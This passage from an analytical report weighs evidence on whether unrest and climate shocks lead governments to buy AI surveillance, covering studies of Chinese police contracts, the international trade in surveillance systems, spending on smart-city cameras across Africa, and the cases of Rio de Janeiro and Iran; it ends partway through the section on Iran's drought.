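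A thunderstorm or a foggy morning can't ruin a year's income, so the instrument probably reflects whether people turn out on a given day much more than hardship. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, similarly notes that rain makes large gatherings hard to organise. However, the published weights for thunder and rain are all positive, which would mean more unrest on stormy days. Storms may hamper the police more than the protesters, or thunder may stand in for something else, such as the summer season in the south. It is therefore unclear exactly what the instrument measures.

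This is weak evidence about drought. The economists looked for the effect of daily weather on unrest the same day, and LASSO drops small effects even when they are real. Their test could easily have missed a drought that emptied reservoirs over a year and led to protests the following spring. China also has large grain reserves and strong police forces, so weather may affect unrest less there than in Kenya or India.

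The forecast that climate stress will increase purchases assumes that officials respond to a protest about water or food as they would to any other. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials may be unable to tell what caused an outbreak of unrest, or may fear that any outbreak will lead to more. Their estimates using the instrument fit this, since purchases rose at least as much after unrest that depended on chance weather as after unrest in general. If drought did bring people onto the streets of a Chinese city, the police would probably buy more AI.

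### Did the systems reduce unrest?

A simple comparison can't show whether police AI works, because police buy it where there is trouble. The economists themselves, as Dizikes (2023), in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, reports, wrote that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest. They asked instead whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI:

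unrest = a × conducive weather + b × AI stock + c × (conducive weather × AI stock) + place + period + local conditions + error

"Conducive weather" is the amount of unrest that the LASSO procedure predicts from the weather and from unrest elsewhere. The important number is c, which is negative if the weather has less effect on unrest where the police own more AI.

The estimates were 0.92 for a and −0.23 for c, so one standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The 95 per cent range for this reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. The reduction was about a third for protests alone and close to zero for demands, as one would expect if the cameras deter people from gathering in public.

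The reduction was larger where police had bought both AI and cameras. Beraja and colleagues put it at half, though their coefficients of 0.91 and −0.57 imply about 62 per cent. Cameras without AI made no difference, which is plausible because footage is unlikely to deter people if nobody has time to watch it.

But the same table shows that prefectures with more of both AI and cameras had more unrest when the weather was average. They had less only when the weather was more than about 0.4 standard deviations more conducive to unrest than average. Prefectures prone to unrest probably bought more equipment, which would explain the difference. Still, the study shows that unrest in these prefectures responded less to conducive weather, and doesn't show that they had less unrest overall.

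AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect, so the result doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local government. Past unrest and local leaders' career ambitions made no clear difference either. Censorship is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a prefecture that spends heavily on police AI may also control its press more tightly.

If the effect is real, it limits how much climate stress can add to purchases. Each round of buying would make the next shock less likely to cause unrest, and so less likely to set off another round. A drought would then increase purchases most in places that have bought little so far.

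Others doubt that AI can also predict dissent. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma", in which arresting more innocent people can create new grievances but making fewer arrests leaves gaps that opponents can use. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 protest organisers. Software that flags 90 of them and 1 per cent of everyone else produces a list of about 10,000 people, of whom fewer than one in a hundred is an organiser. If police raise the threshold so that the software flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent people, the list shrinks to about 1,000, but they may miss half of the organisers.

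The training data are also a problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that after decades of censorship, the data contain only what citizens are willing to say in public. A model trained on them may fail in a crisis, such as a famine or a failed flood rescue, when people start saying things they have never dared to say. These doubts apply mainly to software that forecasts behaviour. They matter less for the study of Chinese purchases, which concerns firms that make facial recognition, because face matching only has to recognise someone.

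### What police contracts did for the firms

The economists also studied firms that won their first public security contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

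Winning any government contract might help a firm, so the economists also compared police contracts with contracts from other agencies in the same troubled places. Firms with police contracts still produced about ten more software products in the simplest comparison. When the economists accounted for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Police contracts signed in quiet places seem to have helped commercial software almost as much. The benefit therefore comes mainly from working with the police, whether or not there has been unrest.

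Data are one likely reason. The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* quotes Fang Ce, who runs the police business of the speech recognition company iFlytek, as saying that police reports are especially valuable to the company because there are so many of them.

Firms with these police contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting as firms with contracts from other agencies. The increase was only 3 to 4 percentage points, however, and the 7,837 firms made just 176 export deals in total. The estimate gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so it mostly describes large groups. Even so, unrest in China may be helping to improve the products that other governments can import.

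### How well the study holds up

The data are public, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Its main weaknesses are the unrest counts and the weather.

Beraja and colleagues argue that censorship distorts their unrest counts less than one might expect. They cite research finding that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, possibly because the central government can learn from it what local officials would prefer to hide. They also compare their counts with others, such as those based on Radio Free Asia, and find similar levels.

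The study assumes that GDELT records an event once however many outlets cover it, but Robertson and colleagues found many duplicates in the American data. If the same is true of the Chinese data, the study partly measures how officials respond to publicity. That wouldn't make the result wrong, since a widely reported protest may well frighten officials more than an unreported one, but it would make the result harder to apply to unrest over a drought in a remote county that no reporter visits.

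A more general criticism applies to weather as an instrument. Suppose one study uses rain to estimate the effect of protests on elections, and another uses it to estimate the effect of income on crime. The second study implies that rain changes income, which might also affect elections, so the first can no longer assume that rain affects elections only through protests. Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 studies in *Rain, rain, go away* and counted 194 potential violations of this assumption. An earlier version, which *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discussed on a Columbia University statistics blog, counted 137. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the direct effects of weather are plausibly large enough to overturn many published results.

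The Chinese study is less open than most to the objection that weather might affect purchases directly. Its instrument relies mainly on local weather combined with unrest elsewhere, and weather alone didn't predict purchases, though that test could have missed a modest direct effect. The simple comparison, which doesn't use weather, also gives an effect of about 0.20, so the link between unrest and purchases would still appear if the instrument were invalid. The finding that AI reduces unrest, however, depends entirely on the weather.

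Neighbouring places also tend to have similar weather. *Spurious Weather Effects (2015)* shows in simulations that when outcomes also follow regional trends, standard tests can detect a nonexistent effect in up to 99 per cent of cases. The Chinese study allows errors to be correlated over time within each prefecture, but it treats neighbouring prefectures as independent, so a storm that crosses ten of them counts almost as ten separate pieces of evidence. The published ranges therefore probably understate the uncertainty of the weather-based results.

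### Purchases since the study ended

The contract data end in 2019, when facial recognition was still spreading through Chinese police forces. Much of that growth came from national policy. ChinaFile, which analysed about 76,000 surveillance purchase notices from 2004 to May 2020, describes a 2015 document in which nine Party and government bodies called for nationwide video surveillance to fight crime and improve "social management". The "period" term removes the effect of such a policy only if the policy affects every prefecture equally. If officials gave priority to places with a reputation for trouble, part of the estimated effect of unrest may be due to the policy.

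National policy also drives the newest purchases. OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* reports that the Financial Times reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents in 2026 and found the most significant modernisation of the country's surveillance network in years. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that authorities in Yaodu asked for about 175 cameras with built-in video analysis, and that police in Datong wanted cameras that recognise gender, posture and clothing. Officers can find a clip by typing a description such as "a woman in a red hat".

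These upgrades followed a directive that the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, issued in 2024 after a series of violent attacks by individuals. Experts linked the attacks to a mental health crisis that lockdowns and a weak economy had made worse. There is no record that protest or weather played a part. A prefecture without unrest would have received the same order from Beijing, so in a repeat of the study its purchases would count as baseline growth.

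The newer systems may nevertheless be better suited to climate-driven unrest than the old ones. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the Financial Times that the older network is a poor tool for judging the intentions of people who aren't already on a watch list. Farmers who march because their wells are dry are unlikely to be on one. Cameras that raise an alarm when a crowd forms can detect a march without identifying the people in it.

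Purchases are also becoming harder to measure by counting contracts or cameras. Some agencies now keep their old cameras and replace only the computers that process the video, which saves money. A small contract for computers may add more surveillance than a large camera contract did in 2016.

The largest recent collection of records is from C4ADS, an American research organisation. It reviewed 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, the latest from January 2026, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. The records cover government purchases in general, and the researchers searched them for terms used by the security services. They found the phrase "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and a description of a function that identifies people who aren't Han Chinese and raises a separate alarm. Another C4ADS report,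 *Hardwired Repression* (2026), found references to American and Taiwanese technology in 2024 and 2025 documents about data centres in Xinjiang.

Buyers who choose their targets by ethnicity or religion have a permanent reason to watch them, regardless of how many protests occur each quarter. In these regions, climate stress probably adds little to demand that is already close to its limit. The Inner Mongolian records could provide a direct test, since they run from December 2013 to January 2026 and cover a dry region where many people depend on grassland. Nobody seems to have compared them with drought data.

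Hong Kong's experience suggests that the response to unrest can also take much longer than one quarter. The city had mass protests in 2019. According to Tatlow and Feng, the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying the police with fingerprint and palm print systems. The police launched SmartView, a network of street cameras, in 2024, and switched on facial recognition across it in November 2026. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the police said the network was meant to protect public order and national security as well as fight crime. The 2019 protests may well have influenced the decision to switch on facial recognition seven years later, but a study that looks only at the next few quarters would miss that influence.

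## The international trade in surveillance systems

China makes its own facial recognition systems, but most governments have to import them, including most of those in the African and Asian countries where drought and food prices have the clearest links to protest. The economists who studied the Chinese police contracts also studied these imports and found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese systems in years of unrest, although the evidence is weaker than it is for police inside China. Other researchers have counted the countries that use AI surveillance or totaled government spending on it. Their figures give an idea of baseline growth.

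### How the economists found the deals

International trade statistics have no product code for artificial intelligence, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled their own list of deals for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's 2019 survey of 176 countries. Software picked out the seller, the buyer and the year from each text, and at least one research assistant checked the result. Only 313 of the sources described a deal.

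The economists then searched every surveyed firm's website and news about those firms, which produced 15,351 more sources. Because a report about surveillance states might have favoured notorious sellers, they also searched for deals by 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a commercial database. The final list has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Chinese firms made 250 of the deals and American firms 215. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which account for 1,488 deals.

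To check how many deals the software missed, the economists read 206 documents about Google that it had rejected and found only two real deals. The software therefore seldom missed a deal that someone had written about, but the test can't measure how many deals went unreported. Firms do publicise some awkward sales, and the economists reproduce announcements of an American sale to Kuwait and a Chinese sale to Saudi Arabia. Buyers are often less open. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) cites an Argentine campaigner, Eduardo Ferreyra, who notes that governments avoid publishing contracts for new surveillance technology.

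Selective disclosure by governments could bias the results on unrest in either direction. A government that has just put down a protest may hide its purchases, making the response look too small, or advertise them to frighten people, making it look too large.

The deals also vary widely in scope. A contract to secure the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau counts as one deal, and so does a national camera network. The list includes sales to private companies. The economists know the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals.

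### Who buys from whom

Mature democracies, which Beraja and colleagues define as countries with a Polity score of 7 or above, made an average of 18.2 deals each to buy surveillance systems, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies are usually richer, which probably explains much of the gap. But autocracies and weak democracies made more deals with Chinese firms, averaging 2.2 each against 1.6 for mature democracies.

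Chinese firms might sell more of everything to such countries, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots. They calculated how much larger the share of autocracies buying surveillance AI from Chinese firms was than the share of mature democracies, then subtracted the same gap for the other technologies. The remaining difference was 22 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from 2 to 42. American exports showed no such difference.

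When the economists used only deals up to 2017, the estimated difference fell to about 17 points and could have been zero. A separate check using only the deals from Feldstein's sources gives the same Chinese figures to three decimal places, so either the two are effectively the same check or one of the tables contains a mistake.

### Chinese deals in years of unrest

To test the effect of unrest, the economists compared each country with itself over time:

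any Chinese deal this year = β × unrest + country + year + error

The outcome is whether a country made at least one deal with a Chinese firm that year, so β is a change in the chance of a deal. The table gives the change in the year of the unrest when unrest is one standard deviation higher. The analysis also covered deals up to two years before and after the unrest. Each range covers four versions of the analysis, with different controls for trade, income and national trends.

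| Buyers | Sellers | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | Chinese | 0.073 to 0.097 | 0.041 to 0.048 |
| Mature democracies | Chinese | −0.055 to −0.074 | 0.049 to 0.053 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | American | 0.110 to 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.152 |

In autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese deal rose by between 7.3 and 9.7 percentage points. These countries averaged 2.2 Chinese deals over 14 years, so their chance of a deal in a typical year was no more than about 16 per cent. An increase of this size would raise that chance by roughly half or more.

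The estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for the lowest runs from slightly below zero to about 15 points, and for the highest from just above zero to 19. In another version, the economists measured the number of deals, which rose by 0.22 to 0.37 standard deviations. That is at least as large as the 0.20 they found for police contracts in Chinese prefectures.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that unrest leads governments to import Chinese technology in particular, because the increase in American deals was not statistically significant. But the American estimates are larger than the Chinese ones (though they may be on a different scale), and their standard errors are about three times as large. The true effect on American sales could therefore be zero or could exceed the effect on Chinese sales. The result for mature democracies is firmer, since even the top of the estimated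 range is a rise of only about four points.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from China in three ways. First, the data are yearly, so a contract signed in March counts as a response to a protest in October of the same year. Second, the economists had no instrument, such as weather, to separate cause from correlation. Third, their measure of unrest covers 12 of GDELT's 20 event categories, including sanctions, investigations, disapproval and coercion. If a government arrests its critics and buys cameras in the same year, the arrests may count as unrest that led to the purchase.

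Some other results do support their explanation. Chinese deals were not unusually common two years before the unrest. Neither imports of other advanced technologies nor Chinese investment and construction clearly rose with unrest, so unrest doesn't seem merely to attract Chinese business in general. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to imports of surveillance AI.

The probability of a deal was 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points lower in the year after the unrest than in the year before it, though the difference could be due to chance. If the dip is real, some governments only bought earlier what they would have bought anyway.

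Even if unrest causes these deals, it seems to explain only a minority of them. If a country's unrest is a standard deviation above its usual level in one year out of six, and this raises the chance of a deal that year by 8.5 percentage points, the average chance over all six years rises by about 1.4 points. That is about a tenth of the typical 16 per cent chance. Climate stress that works through unrest could increase only that tenth.

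### Do the buyers become less democratic?

Beraja and colleagues also compared the quality of elections at the beginning and end of the period, scoring them on factors such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether observers were present. In autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more Chinese AI imports during periods of high unrest went with a fall of about 0.56 in the score. That is a large fall, since these countries' scores typically differ from their average by 0.6.

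The economists think the imports and the decline in democracy may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the imports caused the decline. Imports of American systems during unrest were associated with a similar but less certain decline, so Chinese technology may not be the main factor. Olvera calls it a chicken-and-egg problem, because the statistics can't show whether the purchase or the decline came first.

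Separate scores for different features of elections raise more doubts. Most of the decline came from less peaceful elections and weaker monitoring, and the score for fair elections did not clearly change. The score for peaceful elections falls if there are riots or protests after the vote, so a country with unrest could score worse whether or not it bought any cameras. When the economists counted only smart-city deals, in which the government is explicitly the buyer, the fall was 0.21 with a standard error of 0.24, which could easily be chance.

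Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, only one (about 5 per cent) became an established democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less (about 22 per cent). This difference fits the fear that surveillance entrenches rulers.

Only six of the 44 countries democratised. If those six had been chosen at random, there would have been about an 11 per cent chance that at most one was a heavy importer. If one more heavy importer and one fewer of the other countries had democratised, the split would have been 2 of 21 against 4 of 23, an unremarkable difference. Heavy importers may also have been unlikely to democratise for other reasons, such as oil wealth or a strong army. The comparison is therefore compatible with either a large effect or none.

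### How fast the market was already growing

The trade data give a rough measure of baseline growth. Beraja and colleagues report that over half of the deals in their data were made from 2018 onwards. The four years from 2018 to 2021 therefore had more deals than the ten years from 2008 to 2017, and at least two and a half times as many per year. Some of the difference may come from old web pages disappearing, which makes early deals harder to find, but the increase is still too large for a few droughts to explain.

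Feldstein's index recorded AI surveillance in 43 per cent of countries in 2019 and 54 per cent in 2022, although a broader definition accounts for some of the increase. At that pace, about seven more countries would adopt it each year, and every country would have some form of it by about 2033. Climate stress could then only lead governments to buy more or to use what they have more aggressively, and the index measures neither.

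Facial recognition was the most common type of AI surveillance in 2019, used in 64 countries, followed by smart-city systems in 56 and smart policing in 52, according to Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied 50. The largest non-Chinese supplier, Japan's NEC, supplied 14.

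Democracies are among the main buyers. Just over half of advanced democracies used these systems in 2019, against 37 per cent of autocratic states. In the 2022 edition, 52 of the 97 countries using them were democracies. Feldstein describes a project in Marseille that combines predictive policing software with thousands of cameras from the Chinese company ZTE. American police used facial recognition to identify people who stormed the Capitol in January 2021.

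Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* does not separate lawful from unlawful uses in its index, so a traffic camera in Denmark can count the same as a system that tracks dissidents. The figures therefore don't show that democracies use the systems for repression, but they do show that much of the demand has nothing to do with autocrats' fears.

Feldstein was more concerned about 67 "swing states", which are weak democracies and regimes that combine elections with authoritarian rule. These are also the countries where food prices and drought seem most likely to lead to protests. By 2022, 44 of them already had AI surveillance. Climate stress might prompt the other 23 to buy it for the first time, but they may soon do so anyway.

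Feldstein's count stops in 2022, before governments could easily buy systems built on language models. Nobody seems to have published an international count of these purchases. The Chinese camera upgrades and social media monitoring proposals described earlier show interest, but not how many foreign governments have bought such tools. Counting press releases may also work badly for these tools, because a ministry can run a freely available model on its own computers without signing an import contract. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, sees the ability to suppress any protest as the main danger of AI in authoritarian regimes. If that ability increasingly comes from software, figures for camera purchases will understate growth.

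### What African governments have spent

The best recent figures on spending come from Africa. In March 2026, researchers at the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network reported on smart surveillance of public spaces, including facial recognition and number-plate readers, in 11 countries. The governments had spent at least $2 billion on these systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The true total is certainly higher, because some spending is secret and accounts are incomplete.

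*Nigeria leads Africa in $2.1 Billion AI surveillance spending* (Ijeoma, 2026) lists surveillance spending and the number of cameras by country. The last column shows spending per camera.

| Country | Spending ($ million) | Cameras | Spending per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | $131,000 |
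| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | $10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | not given | – |

Algeria has 5,000 cameras and Rwanda 849, but their costs are unknown. The amounts in the table add up to about $1.93 billion, so the $2.1 billion figure must include other items or contain an error.

Spending per camera differs more than thirtyfold between Egypt and Senegal. Camera prices don't vary that much, so the contracts must cover different things, such as command centres, radios and data networks. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how closely a government watches people. Spending also isn't proportional to population. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, has spent roughly $350 per person, and Nigeria about $2.

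Wairagala Wakabi, one of the report's editors, said in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that governments had introduced the systems over the past five to ten years. Over that period, spending in the countries with known costs works out at an average of $200 million to $400 million a year. This average doesn't show whether yearly spending is rising.

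Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) estimates surveillance spending in Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia at $1 billion a year. Roberts (2023), in *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa*, explains that the research behind this estimate included phone and internet interception, social media monitoring and biometric identification as well as cameras. Comparing it with the $2 billion total in 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that spending had collapsed.

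*Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023) reports that Nigeria signed known surveillance contracts worth at least $2.7 billion between 2013 and 2022. The country's $470 million for smart cameras is about a sixth of that. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but cameras are probably a small part of Nigeria's surveillance spending. A government that wants to know who is planning a protest over food prices may learn more by intercepting phones than from cameras.

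New deals can also change the totals quickly. Ijeoma reports that in March 2026 the Nigerian defence ministry signed a memorandum with the British company MARSS for a $190 million national security network that uses AI, equal to 40 per cent of Nigeria's known spending on smart cameras. The memorandum is not a contract, so the government may never spend the money.

### Loans, crime and sales pitches

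Loans let governments with little money buy surveillance systems. Nigeria provided 15 per cent of the capital for its main police camera network, and China Eximbank, a Chinese state bank, lent the other 85 per cent. On these terms, a government signing a $100 million contract would need only $15 million at first. A drought that cuts tax revenue is therefore less likely to stop the purchase, although the government will have to repay the loan later, possibly during another drought.

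The loans also tend to determine the supplier, as they did in Mauritius. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million Eximbank loan that requires the borrower to buy cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE.

Beraja and colleagues, however, found no clear link across countries between Chinese aid and purchases of Chinese surveillance AI, even when they looked separately at official development assistance, direct financing and other official flows. The two findings are compatible, because the economists measured only whether a country had bought anything at all and so would miss a loan that turned a pilot project into a national network. Loans may also mostly determine whom a government buys from. One of their measures of Chinese finance had a small positive link with purchases, just short of the usual threshold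 for statistical significance.

Governments usually say they buy surveillance systems to fight crime and terrorism. The African researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduced either, and court records rarely showed convictions that relied on the footage. Feldstein reports that Pakistani authorities installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, yet total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed level or rose over the next several years.

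A system that fails to reduce crime may still have been bought for that purpose, since governments buy many things that don't work. Which countries buy the systems and where they install them are better evidence of motive. Zambia and Senegal spent heavily despite having no serious terrorist threat, and in Mozambique the researchers found cameras in places where the political opposition was concentrated. But India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya do face terrorism, insurgencies or large arrivals of refugees, and Feldstein considers it logical that such countries would invest in surveillance. Climate stress could raise demand indirectly by increasing refugee arrivals, but nobody has measured by how much.

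Sellers also make buying easy. Wakabi describes complete packages of cameras, software, training and technical support, which suit a city government with few engineers. One state's purchase can also prompt a rival neighbour to seek the same capabilities. Some officials may simply want to look powerful. People in the Philippines described their government's Chinese systems to Feldstein as "security theater".

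The University of Oxford's *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* attributes the spread of these tools to both Chinese motives and African governments' own wish to build state capacity. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, writes that most governments want to choose among several suppliers without aligning with either China or the United States. Saudi Arabia has used Huawei for safe cities, the British company BAE for mass surveillance and NEC for facial recognition cameras. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, also name the United States, Israel, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries as active in the field. With so many sellers, one country's refusal to sell is unlikely to stop a government from getting the surveillance it wants after a disaster.

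Falling prices probably matter too, but these data can't show how much. The median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million and the median deal from elsewhere $21.5 million. The economists don't know how much equipment each deal included, so Chinese suppliers may have provided much more for about the same price. Feldstein says that surveillance AI is becoming cheaper and that Chinese state subsidies help keep import prices low.

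Nobody has worked out how much of the market's growth comes from each of these causes. They also overlap, since a cheap loan, a crime wave and a vendor's sales effort may all contribute to one contract.

### Adding the weather

Nobody seems to have compared countries' climate exposure with their purchases of surveillance systems. The closest result is in an appendix to the trade study, where Beraja and colleagues tested 167 economic, political and social characteristics of the importing countries, one at a time. None of them measured rainfall, temperature or disasters. But countries with an above-average share of workers in farming were about 21 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other technologies. The difference for autocracies and weak democracies was almost the same.

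This difference is more likely to reflect poverty than climate. Countries that depend on farming tend to be poorer and less democratic, and low income per head went with a similar difference. These countries are also more exposed to drought, so climate could be an explanation too, and a comparison between countries can't separate the two.

A better study would add a yearly measure of drought, heat and flooding to the existing list of deals and test whether each country buys more in the years after a shock than it did before. It would have to follow each country for at least five years, since a shock may only lead a government to buy earlier than planned. It would also need the stated purpose of each contract, to distinguish police cameras from systems for evacuations or borders, and the dates of any loans and disaster aid. Repeating the test for imports of robots or other machinery would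 show whether shocks change spending more generally.

The main difficulty is that the effect may be too small to detect. If a drought of one standard deviation raises unrest by 0.1 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, and unrest affects deals as strongly as the trade study suggests, the drought would raise the chance of a Chinese deal by about 0.85 percentage points. With the study's 1,226 observations, the standard error would be about one percentage point even in good conditions, so the estimate could easily fall between −1 and +3 points. Reliable detection would require about ten times as much data. A national study that found no effect would therefore be only weak evidence that climate doesn't matter.

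Local records are more promising. The 2023 research on five African countries used over 2,400 procurement records, according to Privacy International's *Five African countries spend over $1 billion a year on surveillance*. If the records include dates and places, researchers could match them with local rainfall data. The quickest test would use public data on Chinese prefectures, replacing daily weather with a measure of drought over the previous year. India would be more revealing because it has elections, frequent droughts, an active press and many cities that buy their own systems.

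## Case histories of climate events and new monitoring

Several places have had both climate shocks and new surveillance systems. Such a case supports the idea that climate stress raises demand for these systems only if it meets several conditions. The weather has to be linked to climate change, and unrest or displacement should follow, unless officials wanted the system for disaster relief. The government also has to have bought the system after the event, and not as part of an earlier plan. What officials said the system was for, and how they later used it, shows whether it served to control people or only to protect them.

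So many cities have bought cameras in the past fifteen years that a purchase follows almost any event, including elections and football tournaments. Places where a severe shock led to no new monitoring are therefore just as informative.

### Rio de Janeiro: from flood warnings to face recognition

Many of Rio's poorer neighbourhoods stand on steep hills, where heavy rain causes flash floods. A deadly storm in 2010 led the mayor, Eduardo Paes, to set up a city operations centre, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). The storm was a climate shock, but accounts of the centre's founding don't include an estimate of whether climate change made the rain heavier, so the link to long-term climate stress is weak.

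The American company IBM built the centre. *Brazilian City Government and IBM Cooperate to Create a Smarter City* (2010), a trade notice based on the company's announcement, gives flash floods and landslides as examples of what it would handle. Grist's *IBM heads to Rio with its Smarter Cities program* (2010) reported that it would open on 31 December and give emergency teams weather forecasts and information about hospitals. Before the centre opened, IBM was already promoting wider use, advertising the system as "extensible to any event occurring in the city", such as the New Year's party on Copacabana beach.

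Officials set up the centre to manage disasters, not because they feared unrest. Rio might have built something similar without the storm, since it was already due to host World Cup matches in 2014 and the Olympics in 2016 and would probably have wanted a control room for both. The storm may have affected only when the centre opened and what it did first.

In its early years the centre mostly did what the city had promised. AS/COA's *Melding Technology and Urban Management* describes a staff of 400 who worked largely on traffic, weather and emergencies such as power cuts, and also monitored street brawls and riots. The centre didn't deal directly with public security, but police officers were part of its team. By 2013 it was receiving live pictures from almost 600 cameras along the city's main roads.

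Global Voices' *IBM, Cisco Supply Brazil with Surveillance Tools for World Cup* (2013) reports that control centres in Rio and in the state of Minas Gerais were crucial to police strategy against the mass protests of June 2013. The Rio installations cost 104.5 million reais (about $44 million), of which the state government paid 70 per cent and the federal government the rest. They appear to have been a state-run policing operation, separate from the flood centre. The two are easy to confuse because IBM supplied both and police worked beside other emergency services in each. The 2013 protests are therefore poor evidence that police used a flood centre against protesters.

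The evidence from the past two years is much better. CIVITAS, the city's intelligence centre, supports police investigations. In July 2025 the city government announced plans for cameras that would cover every blind spot and busy road and recognise faces and vehicles (Prefeitura do Rio, 2025). An AI system called IRIS would compare information from different databases and detect suspicious behaviour. Paes, who was mayor again, promoted the plan as a way to prevent crime as well as help the police investigate it.

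CIVITAS can also search recorded video for a person's clothes or a car's colour and direction. In October, Prefeitura do Rio (2025) distinguished this from face recognition because the search uses a description and doesn't need anyone's identity. Davi Carreiro, the head of CIVITAS, said the operations centre had been monitoring the city since 2010 and that the new cameras made this work faster and more intelligent.

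Fifteen years after the storm, CIVITAS, which helps the police, shares a building with the people who watch for floods. In January 2026 it moved into new headquarters that take up almost a whole floor of the operations centre, according to Rio City Hall (2026). Its staff of agents and analysts grew from 38 to 110, and its budget is 180 million reais a year.

The city gives crime as its reason for the new cameras, and no further flood prompted them. The storm can explain the building and some of the road cameras, but not why Rio wanted face recognition in 2025.

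### How a disaster system reaches the police

Disaster systems save lives. Kim and Boulanin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Security*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, that AI can make early warnings and long-term hazard models more efficient and could help robots deliver aid. It can also extract information from satellite images where other data is scarce, as it often is in fragile countries that are highly exposed to climate hazards. A city that rejected all such technology could leave hillside families without warning of a landslide.

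However, these tasks need very different amounts of personal information. Officials can warn people of a flood using rain gauges, river levels and a map of the slopes, without knowing anyone's name. To plan an evacuation, they need a rough count of the people in each district. To hand out cash, they usually need to know who the recipients are. A register of displaced families with photographs and phone numbers would be very useful to police, who have little use for river gauges. Governments can therefore get much of the protection without building a database of identities.

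Cameras are harder to confine to one purpose, as Rio's history shows. A city first connects the cameras of several agencies to one control room, because a landslide can affect traffic, ambulances and power lines at once. Police join the team because someone has to close the roads. Later, even without another disaster, the city buys software that searches the footage for people, and then a policing unit gets its own staff and budget, and perhaps a floor in the same building.

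An example with invented numbers shows why adding police surveillance to an existing camera network can be cheap. Suppose the network costs $50 million, and software that searches its footage for people costs another $5 million. A mayor who thinks the police use is worth $20 million won't spend $55 million on it. After a flood, the mayor builds the network to manage emergencies. The police use now costs only another $5 million, so the mayor buys the software. The flood has increased adoption even though the mayor wants to watch people no more than before.

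The flood explains the monitoring network only if the city would not have built it for some other reason. If the city was going to need one for the Olympics, the flood explains very little.

Software that reads social media is even easier to reuse, because aid agencies and interior ministries want such similar information. An agency might look for posts about empty taps to send tankers, and a ministry might use the same posts to find out who is angry. Kim and Boulanin accept that AI could in theory track grievances caused by climate change, but they see many practical problems and warn that authoritarian governments could misuse such tools. They also point out that relief based on social media may neglect people who don't use it.

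### Iran: face recognition bought before the drought

Iran has had both a severe drought linked to climate change and secret purchases of face recognition, but the purchases began first.

World Weather Attribution, a group of climate scientists who study individual disasters, analyzed Iran's drought in *Human-induced climate change compounded by socio-economic water stressors increased severity* (2025). They measured drought with an index that subtracts potential evaporation from rainfall and expresses the result in standard deviations from normal. Iran scored −2.00 for the five years to June 2025, on the edge of their most severe category.

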